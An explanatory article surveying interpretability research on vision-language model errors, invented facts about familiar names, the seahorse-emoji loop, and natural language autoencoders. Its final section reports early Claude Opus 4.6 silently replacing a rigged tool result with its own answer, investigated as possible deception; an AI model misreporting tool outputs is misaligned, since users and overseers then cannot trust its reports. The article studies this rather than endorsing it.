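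The researchers recorded the attention weights from the position where the answer begins to each picture token, averaged over the heads in a layer. Raw weights can mislead, because transformers attend heavily to some tokens whatever the question is. So they also ran each model with the instruction "Write a general description of the image" and divided one set of weights by the other:

relative attention = attention with the question / attention with the general instruction

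They then added up the relative attention inside the answer's box and divided it by the average total for all boxes of the same size in that picture. This attention ratio is 1 if the answer's box gets as much relative attention as the average box. In all four models, the ratio was well above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

A ratio above 1 means that the right box received more attention than the average box, but not necessarily the most. Since attention is never negative, at most 1/r of the boxes can receive r times the average or more, by Markov's inequality. A ratio of 4 therefore puts the box in the top quarter, but a ratio of 1.2 puts it only in the top 83%. The comparison between right and wrong answers also uses averages, so it doesn't show how often the model attended to the right place when it answered wrongly.

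### What cropping changes

If the models attend to the right place, they may still be unable to make out what is there. Zhang and colleagues split the questions by the size of the answer's box. A small box covered less than 0.5% of the picture, which for LLaVA-1.5 is an area of under three patches, and a large one covered at least 5%. They then cut out the area around the box, enlarged it, and gave it to the model along with the original picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

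| Model | Small box, no crop | Small box, with crop | Large box, no crop | Large box, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 | 55.76 | 36.32 | 45.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79 | 69.60 | 45.30 | 53.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 | 69.95 | 50.65 | 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 | 70.35 | 68.60 | 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 | 75.63 | 69.17 | 71.72 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors. The crops helped most where the text was smallest, which supports this, but with the crops, four of the five models did better on the small boxes than on the large ones. If the groups differed only in size, enlarging the text should have closed the gap without reversing it. The groups may differ in other ways, such as the large boxes containing longer text. A crop also both adds detail and shows the model where to look, so the improvement may not come from the added detail alone.

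The researchers next used the model's own attention to choose the crop. They slid windows over the map of relative attention, picked one that stood out from its surroundings, and enlarged that part of the picture. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.80% to 55.17%, or to 56.06% with a version that also used gradients. Crops chosen by separate image models never raised accuracy above 49.42%, so LLaVA's attention carried useful information about where the answer was. Averaged over boxes of all sizes, the crops based on the known answer had added about 17 points, roughly twice as much. The automatic windows may have missed some answers or been too wide.

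On V*, a benchmark of very large pictures, automatic cropping raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.41% to 62.30%. Most of this gain depended on splitting the picture into blocks and computing attention for each one. With attention computed from the whole shrunken picture, accuracy reached only 47.64%. So when shrinking removes the object almost entirely, LLaVA's attention seems not to locate it either. Zhang and colleagues found that cropping did little for questions about counting or the relations between objects, which often involve more than one region.

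### Highlighting without enlarging

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, made the same observation about attention but drew a different conclusion. They used pictures in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and measured how well a layer's attention separates the marked patches from the rest. They used AUROC, the chance that a random patch inside the evidence receives more attention than a random patch outside it, so guessing gives 50%. Each model's best layers scored between 80% (Gemma 3 4B) and 92% (the two LLaVA-1.5 models). These figures combine right and wrong answers, but when the researchers plotted the two separately, the deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to other patches in both cases.

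They then darkened the parts of the picture that received little attention. Each pixel in a patch with smoothed attention score e, from 0 to 1, keeps a fraction 0.5 + 0.5e of its brightness. Across eight models and four sets of questions about documents, receipts, posters and photographs, exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. LLaVA-NeXT 7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. Simply telling a model to focus on the relevant evidence changed its score by less than a percentage point.

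Liu and colleagues conclude that the models take in the visual evidence but fail to use it. They suggest that associations learned from text may override what the image shows. For example, one model linked "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

Two details of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models ran out of memory when the researchers tried to extract their attention, so their highlighting came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-NeXT's large gain therefore shows that it can benefit from another model's highlighting, not that its own attention had found the evidence. The prompt for highlighted pictures also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches. A fair control would use that prompt with the unaltered picture.

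With highlighting, the four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which removed only about 11% to 21% of their errors.

When a model attends to the right place but answers wrongly, Zhang and colleagues think the detail is missing, while Liu and colleagues think it is present but unused. Attention weights can't resolve this because they don't show what a patch's activations contain. Highlighting is better evidence than cropping that the model fails to use detail it has, because darkening the background doesn't enlarge the text. But highlighting still changes the encoder's input, and a plainer background might make the text easier to encode.

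### The older dispute over attention weights

Researchers had already debated what attention weights explain in text classifiers. They often presented a map of the weights as the reason for a classification, saying, for example, that a model rated a film review as favourable because it attended to the word "brilliant". *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if this were so, shifting the attention to other words should change the classification.

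They tested this in two ways. First they randomly shuffled a trained model's attention weights among the words of each text. Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the model's own while keeping its output within a small tolerance of the original. They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to ln 2 (about 0.69) for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, very different weights gave essentially the same output. One likely reason is that the activations at each word already include information from neighbouring words.

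In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the search had computed new weights for each text separately, whereas a real model produces its weights for every text by the same learned procedure. Nobody had shown that a model could produce the adversarial weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They also proposed checking whether a model's weights are meaningful by placing them in a simpler network.

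Later results depended on the task and the training. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that adversarial attention was harder to obtain from classifiers also trained to predict hidden words (masked language modelling). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train rival models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention. So the 2019 finding does not hold for every model, and researchers have to check case by case whether the weights matter.

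In studies of vision-language models, Zhang et al. and Liu et al. found similar attention behind right and wrong answers, the converse of Jain and Wallace's finding of different attention behind the same answer. By 2025, more careful investigators used attention to pick out a region of the image, then cropped, highlighted or masked that region to see whether the answer changed. Liu et al. note that attention may not capture everything about how a model locates evidence.

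### Separating encoding from use

Finding out whether the detail is missing or unused requires examining the activations at the right place. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, did this for questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. Suppose a traffic light is red and the model answers "green". They apply the logit lens to each picture token inside the traffic light's box and compare the rank of "red" with the ranks of other colours. If "red" ranks above eight out of ten, the score is 0.8. A small classifier uses the scores from all layers to determine whether the colour is encoded, and a second one does the same for the object. Picture tokens come before the question and cannot draw on it, so these probes can't pick up hints from its wording.

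By this test, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because a probe might guess a colour from the surroundings, the researchers also calculated a minimum. They blurred or partly hid the object and counted how often the probe then found nothing:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found after blurring or hiding)

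Both probabilities are for questions the model got wrong. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of these questions. The published minimum of 77.5% implies that it found nothing in about 69.3% of the degraded versions, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. Qwen's minimum is 61.0%. The formula assumes that the probe is at least as likely to find nothing when the evidence is truly absent as when it is blurred. That is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, because we don't know in which cases the evidence is truly absent.

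"Unused" evidence is a broader category here than in Liu and colleagues' work, so these figures support their view less than they appear to. The investigators told the probe which box to examine, but the model had to find the traffic light itself, so a model that never located it would still count as having unused evidence. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's region, they corrected errors with detected evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. Attending more to the right place therefore helps with some mistakes, even if the model was already attending to it more than to other places.

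The results are also compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the questions differ. A patch that is too coarse to preserve the letters on a sign can still preserve the colour of a traffic light.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined cases where the picture contradicts what is usually true, such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. In ten models, probes recovered the visual attribute about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. The gap between the competing answers' logits in the final layer predicted the outcome much better (a correlation of 0.847), as expected, since the model chooses its answer from those logits. Steering the activations in early layers improved accuracy by at most 3.8% and made some models worse in some settings.

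*Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result, using yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model, the logit lens showed the right answer as the top prediction in at least one middle layer. Patching those layers with activations from other pictures almost never produced the right answer. It failed in all 50 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 and all 44 for Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no causal effect on the output.

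His own figures suggest that the middle layers may not have encoded an answer. When the model wrongly said "no", those layers ranked the correct "yes" first 95% to 100% of the time. When it wrongly said "yes", they ranked the correct "no" first less than 5% of the time. Middle layers that favour "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same figures.

The patching test was also very unlikely to succeed. Genpei Zhang took activations only from pictures that the model answered correctly and whose correct answer was the opposite of the misjudged picture's. If the model wrongly answered "no" about one picture, the activations came from another picture where it correctly answered "no". There is little reason to expect a "yes" from copying activations between two runs that both end in "no".

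Some errors arise after the model encodes an image but before it uses the encoded information. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) looked for the internal codes that attach a location to the word for an object when a model answers questions about where objects are. In LLaVA, wrong codes led to wrong answers, so the reasoning that followed was not at fault. The researchers masked parts of the picture to tell whether the encoder or the later transfer to the language model had produced a wrong code. If masking the object affects the code less than masking something else, the encoder is probably detecting the object badly.

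### Errors in current models

Pictures still cause most of the simple mistakes that leading models make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated run and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text.

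The 73% depends partly on the choice of questions, which were built from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong. "Visual perception" also names a type of task, so it doesn't explain why a model failed. A model could fail on the neon sign because it picked the wrong letter, the encoder lost the colour, or the encoded colour didn't affect the answer. Longer reasoning can't restore a detail that the encoder lost, and it might not retrieve one that was encoded.

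The five best models reached 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough. If a model answers the same question about the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, the encoder probably did not cause the error. In the usual design, the encoder's output for a given picture is the same each time, and only the choice of words varies. The correct answer might still have been a guess, so this would need checking on questions with many possible answers.

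Outsiders cannot read the activations of most leading models, but they can separate some causes of wrong answers by changing the input. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) does this for questions that need outside knowledge, such as when a building in a photograph was completed. If the model recognises the building but gives the wrong date, the researchers name the building in the question. If the model then answers correctly, it had the fact but could not recall it from the picture. If the model doesn't recognise the building, they check whether degrading the picture caused the failure. They also train probes to predict the results of these tests from the model's activations.

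*See, Think, Use* (2026) sorts errors into failures of seeing, thinking and use without using activations. It asks two extra questions about each item, and it measures use by changing the picture while keeping the question the same. The failures of use appeared on pictures that contradict a common expectation, such as the blue banana. An investigator could run the same test on a closed model, but would first have to decide which expectation the altered picture should contradict.

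## Invented facts about familiar names, and an emoji that does not exist

When a chatbot credits a researcher with other people's work, or says there is a seahorse emoji, nothing in the prompt shows that it is wrong, so someone has to check the paper's list of authors, or Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers can display. Researchers have looked inside language models for the causes of both mistakes and describe very different faults.

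### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they worked. Without chat formatting, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but such sentences in its training text usually continue with a sport, so a sport was a good prediction. Later training discourages such guesses when the model acts as an assistant. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and declined to answer. The researchers investigated what had stopped it from guessing.

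The researchers built a replacement model, in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for Haiku's feed-forward layers. The transcoder has 30 million features, which are sparse like those of an SAE. The attention patterns come from Haiku, and correction terms make up the remaining difference between the two models on a given prompt. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature raised or lowered other features and the output. They named the features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings.

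The graph for the Batkin question had two competing paths. Features for sports promoted the name of a sport, while a group the researchers called "can't answer" promoted the apology. The "can't answer" features got much of their input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, which suggests that Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect, and these also seemed to activate whenever a name appeared.

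If so, something must switch the default off when Haiku answers. The researchers guessed that features for familiar people and topics do this, and checked by asking which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features related to Jordan activated features the researchers called "known entity" and "known answer". These inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

The researchers were already looking for something that prevents a model from inventing facts, and a study by Javier Ferrando and colleagues had linked familiarity features to declining to answer in another model. But the method did not require anyone to specify beforehand that declining might be the default.

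### A paper Karpathy did not write

When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When the user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the Anthropic study, Haiku declined to name one.

None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name without knowing any of his papers. The familiar name weakened the default, and Haiku produced a title that suited a deep learning researcher.

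They tested the account by changing the features in Haiku itself:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives replies such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
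| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

The researchers had expected a refusal when they activated "unknown name" on the Jordan question, and the result surprised them. They also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their original activations, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

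Suppressing the "known answer" features disturbed Haiku's correct answer about Jordan as well as its invented one about Karpathy, so these features seem to allow answers whether or not they are true. To test whether familiarity causes inventions, one could take researchers whose papers Haiku cannot name and compare those it knows for other reasons, such as a podcast, with those it does not know. If familiarity is the cause, Haiku should invent papers more often for the familiar researchers, and suppressing the familiarity features should remove most of that difference.

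### Familiarity in other models

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined two SAE features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. One is more active on known names of films, songs, cities and basketball players, and the other on unknown ones. A name counts as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it gets every fact wrong.

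Che and Li confirmed that the unknown-name feature can make the model decline. When they added a large multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, from the name to the end of the prompt, the model declined 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. But this pushed the feature far above any value it had taken on ordinary prompts. When they set the feature to a high but natural value, at the last token of the name only, the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. An unnaturally high value at the same token raised the rate by 12 points.

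They also paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones, which the model declined 27.7 percentage points more often. They then copied the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown-name question into its known-name partner. If this feature caused the difference, the model should then have declined the known-name questions nearly as often as the unknown-name ones. This reproduced only 12% of the difference, or about 3.4 points, and copying the known-name feature the same way reproduced 5%. Copying values from the known-name questions into the unknown-name ones removed 7% of the difference for the unknown-name feature and 20% for the known-name feature. None of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, though with 148 pairs the experiment could have missed a modest one.

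So later layers respond to large changes in the unknown-name feature, but the feature has little effect at the values it normally takes. Lindsey and colleagues also needed large changes to get an effect, which raises the same doubt about their circuit. Their case is somewhat different because they changed groups of features, and a group may matter even when no single feature in it does.

Familiarity did have a large effect when Che and Li stopped relying on single SAE features. They subtracted the average activations for known names from the average for unknown names, and used the resulting direction in the same copying experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown name into a question about a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but the reverse copy removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Neither model seems to control declining through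 a single component. Llama may carry the same information in several places, so that adding it in one place is enough to make the model decline, while removing it from one place changes little. Gemma may need several components to act together.

Some results are harder to reconcile with the Haiku account. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a model with a direction in its activations that perfectly separates invented names from real ones. For the question "Capital of Norlandia?", the logit lens at layer 25 gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name, as the next token. The direction that detected the fake name lowered the scores of words that would begin a refusal, which pushed the model towards making something up. Che and Li also cite a replication in Qwen by Caio Vicentino, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration (how well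 a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Ablating several features together increased invention.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well models recognise people's names. Some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography. If the latter models have a default tendency to decline, it is too weak to affect their answers.

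None of these experiments directly tests the Karpathy case, in which a model recognises a name but has learned too little about the person to answer. Ferrando and colleagues excluded names about which the model got exactly one fact right, and these probably include many such cases. Che and Li mainly measured how often models decline to answer, rather than how often they invent facts.

In another experiment, which comes closer, Che and Li asked 500 questions twice, once with a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", and once with a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names. Copying all the activations at the end of the name from the common-name run into the rare-name run recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Che and Li count this against the feature because copying it did not reproduce the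 gain. But the familiar-name account requires a familiarity signal that is separate from the facts, and copying such a signal would not improve accuracy either.

### The seahorse emoji

According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a user on X posted a screenshot in September 2025 of ChatGPT failing to recognise that there is no seahorse emoji. Others soon found that the question could send chatbots into a loop. In the test reported in heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT produced horses, unicorns and sea animals and contradicted itself before it arrived at the right answer, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

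In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), the AI researcher Theia Vogel used the logit lens to investigate why language models behave erratically when asked about an emoji that does not exist. The post opens with replies from GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of these three models, so the lens can explain their behaviour only if they work in the same way as an open model.

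Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes the explanation and credits it to Brian Huang. To write an emoji, a model has to produce final activations that resemble the output weights for that emoji. For a seahorse emoji, it produces something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", and the token whose weights best match those activations gets the highest logit.

As a simplified example, suppose the final activations are three numbers, for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", and the model has set all three to 1. A fish emoji with weights (1, 0, 1) scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and so does a horse emoji with weights (0, 1, 1). The plain word "horse", with weights (0, 1, 0), scores 1. A seahorse emoji with weights (1, 1, 1) would get the highest score, 3, but there is no such token, so the model writes a fish or horse emoji.

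On this account, the layers before the output step worked correctly. The same method would give the right result for a fish emoji, because that one exists. The evidence from the lens is limited, though, because the question contains the words "seahorse" and "emoji", so a lens would probably show related tokens even if they had no part in choosing the fish. An investigator could test the account by adding a made-up token whose output weights match "seahorse" plus "emoji", which the model should then choose. They could also remove the "emoji" part of the activations, after which the model should write the word "seahorse".

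The missing token explains why the model writes the wrong symbol, but not why it first answers that the emoji exists. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offers two possible reasons. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the claim may be common in the training text. Or models may generalise from the many other sea animals in Unicode, as people perhaps do. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018. A lens reading could not show which reason is right, because it does not show which training texts produced an answer.

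### Why the model corrects itself and fails again

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next step. The fish emoji is therefore in the model's input only after the model has written it. The input then contains both the text introducing a seahorse emoji and the fish, so later layers can detect the mismatch. This follows from how the models work, but explanations of what happens next are conjecture.

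Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a theory from a user named van der Meulen. According to this theory, training text contains many statements followed by corrections, so once the fish appears, a phrase such as "actually, correction" becomes the most likely continuation, and the model tries again and gets stuck. Vogel's account suggests why the second attempt also fails. The text still calls for a seahorse emoji, so the model probably builds the same combination again, and no token matches it. Comparing the activations just before each attempt could test this. The loop may end because the failed attempts accumulate in the input and make "there isn't one" a more likely continuation.

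Van der Meulen also suggests that the failure starts when the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", which leads it towards other sea animals. On Vogel's account, the split should not matter. An animal with no emoji and a single-token name should cause the same failure, as long as the model treats the emoji as real.

Newer models do better, though not reliably. In one of Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji* polls, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 correctly answered no, while GPT-5 answered yes. In another, GPT-5.4 and four other models answered no, but Kimi K2.5 answered yes. Kimi K2.5 gave March 2020 as the approval date and a code number that Opper notes belongs to the bison emoji.

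### A misfiring signal and a missing emoji

If Lindsey and colleagues are right about Haiku, its familiarity features were active as if it could name a paper by Karpathy, though it could not. In principle, investigators could detect this mismatch without knowing what Karpathy wrote, by testing whether any title is as strongly linked to his name inside the model as "Basketball" is to Jordan's. They would still need a list of his papers to establish that the answer was false.

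The model represents a seahorse emoji much as it represents emojis that exist, so there may be no internal conflict to find before it tries to write one. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, calls this a vocabulary gap. But many models can spell out a rare character with several tokens, so a real emoji may also lack a token of its own. An investigator therefore has to check Unicode, rather than the model's vocabulary, to find out whether the emoji exists.

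If Unicode added a seahorse emoji tomorrow, the answer "yes" would become true without any change to the model, because its truth depends on facts outside the model. Similarly, if Karpathy had been an author of the ImageNet paper, the title Haiku gave would have been correct, but Haiku would still have been at fault for guessing.

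## An English prompt answered in Russian, and a tool result ignored

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its researchers noticed that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. They also found that the model sometimes ignored the result of a calculation it had run at a user's request. The system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, lists both errors as case studies.

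The researchers investigated them with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method. A probe requires a hypothesis and an SAE produces features that someone has to name, but an NLA requires neither step, so its output might mention a cause that nobody had considered. The output might also be wrong, and much of the debate about NLAs is about how to tell when it is.

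### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, describes a single activation, here taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the numbers for that token with the activation. The verbaliser does not see the conversation that the activation came from.

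The second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the description an explanation, but "reading" is more neutral, since critics dispute whether the description explains anything.

The two models train together to minimise the loss

L = E_h E_z ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is a reading that the verbaliser writes for it, and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from the reading. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. E means an average, taken over many activations and over the readings the verbaliser might write for each.

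The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E_h ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that reconstructing from the readings is no better than guessing the average.

Training has two stages because a verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, having never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and describes what a language model might represent internally at each cutoff. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

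The second stage uses the loss above. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser outputs words, which can't be adjusted gradually, so it learns by reinforcement: training makes readings with lower reconstruction error more likely. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the readings to be in English. Gibberish would score just as well if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The first stage gives the verbaliser a readable style. To help preserve that style, the second stage adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's next-word probabilities have moved from what they were after the first stage.

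Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the readings contained a hidden code. They shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. The reconstructor therefore seems to use the ordinary meaning of the text, though the text could still be false.

### Russian before the vodka

In the transcript the researchers published, a user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The switch did not depend on the word "vodka". Russian appeared in the readings at tokens before "vodka", where the model could not yet have processed the word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

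They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the readings for the names of languages. In each case, the name of the reply's language appeared in the readings well before the model began to write in it. The names of other foreign languages hardly ever appeared, so the verbaliser was not just mentioning languages at random.

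According to the readings, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Because this idea appeared so early and persisted for so long, the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which a foreign prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would do better if it could infer the original language from traces in the English prompt. The researchers searched the training data for such examples and found them.

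From the readings, the researchers got the claim that the model was inferring a native language for the user. They then added the idea of mismatched pairs from their knowledge of how such data is made. The search tested this hypothesis because it could have found no such pairs. It shows that the suspected cause existed, but not that it produced the whole effect. Testing that would require training a copy of the model without the faulty pairs and seeing whether the switching stopped.

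The diagnosis also doesn't show which features of the user's English were the cue, only that "vodka" was not. With the horse classifier, investigators could identify the copyright tag and cut it out. Here, they could look for the cue by rewriting the start of the message one phrase at a time until the readings no longer mention Russian.

### 491 or 492

The second error, found in an automated audit of the model's behaviour, was that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In the example the researchers studied, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

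The number was right, but the report was misleading, because the user had asked for the tool's answer and the model had instructions to report results accurately. According to those instructions, users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, so the model might have been deliberately deceiving a user who could not check.

The readings suggested that the model had already worked out 491 itself and went back to that number when it wrote its reply. References to deception and to an incorrect answer appeared in the readings only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it wrote but had not planned to deceive anyone.

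An NLA describes one activation, at one position in one layer, and has no access to where the information came from, so it can't establish by itself that a model "went back" to an earlier number. The researchers therefore drew an attribution graph, the method Lindsey and colleagues had used on Haiku's answers about familiar names. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the earlier number influenced it more.

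This is good corroboration, because the graph is built from SAE features and gradients and doesn't depend on anything the verbaliser wrote. But the graph's numbers are only estimates of influence, so a more direct test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and check whether the model then reports 492. If the account is right, the model should also report whatever the rigged tool returns when a problem is too hard to solve without the tool, because it would have no answer of its own to report instead. Anyone could check this without access to the model's internals.

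The conclusion about deception has less support because the graph traced numbers rather than intentions. That conclusion depends on where certain words did and did not appear in the verbaliser's readings, and the verbaliser often gets individual words wrong.

### False details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that readings contain false statements. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the reading included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were right 64% of the time about the theme of a text, 28% about named people or things, and 24% about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

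The researchers therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because these are more often true. "The user is Russian" is closer to a theme than a detail and recurred throughout the transcript, so it is the kind of claim that is more often correct.

Recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the same verbaliser writes every reading. If it tends to misinterpret a certain kind of activation, it will repeat the error wherever similar activations occur. It is also a full language model, so it can make inferences that the model under study never made. For example, if the activations recorded only that the English was slightly unusual, the verbaliser might infer that the writer was Russian, especially if it began as a copy of a model that tends to make the same mistake. The readings match the language of the later reply,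 which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since both models could make the same inference from the same cues. A probe for the user's language, trained on ordinary multilingual conversations, would be a useful independent check.

The descriptions Claude writes for the first stage are another possible source of error. To see how much they matter, the researchers behind *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary descriptions. For the other, they asked Claude to write nonsense related to the text but entirely false. They then had a language model judge whether each claim in the finished readings was true of the text:

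| Descriptions in the first stage | FVE after first stage | FVE at the end | True claims after first stage | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, though more than 99% of what it wrote was false. There are two likely reasons. First, even when told to make things up, Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and that word helps the reconstructor a lot. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, false claims can carry information if they are consistently false in the same way. If the verbaliser described every recipe as a text about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means a recipe.

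In a companion experiment, the researchers ended every first-stage description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, after the Roman senator Cato. The sentence disappeared from the readings within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training seems to remove statements that don't help reconstruction, but false statements can help and so may remain.

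These results come from one small model and a fifth of the usual training data. The Opus 4.6 NLA's readings contain far fewer false claims, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so a better reconstruction score does not mean more accurate readings.

### What the reconstruction score can check

One way to test a single claim is to delete it and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls the resulting drop in quality the claim's grounding and distinguishes it from truth, since a grounded claim can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

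*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the weakness by comparing the true account of an activation with alternatives. Across 40 conversations, the true account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time. With one false claim, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so that result might have been chance.

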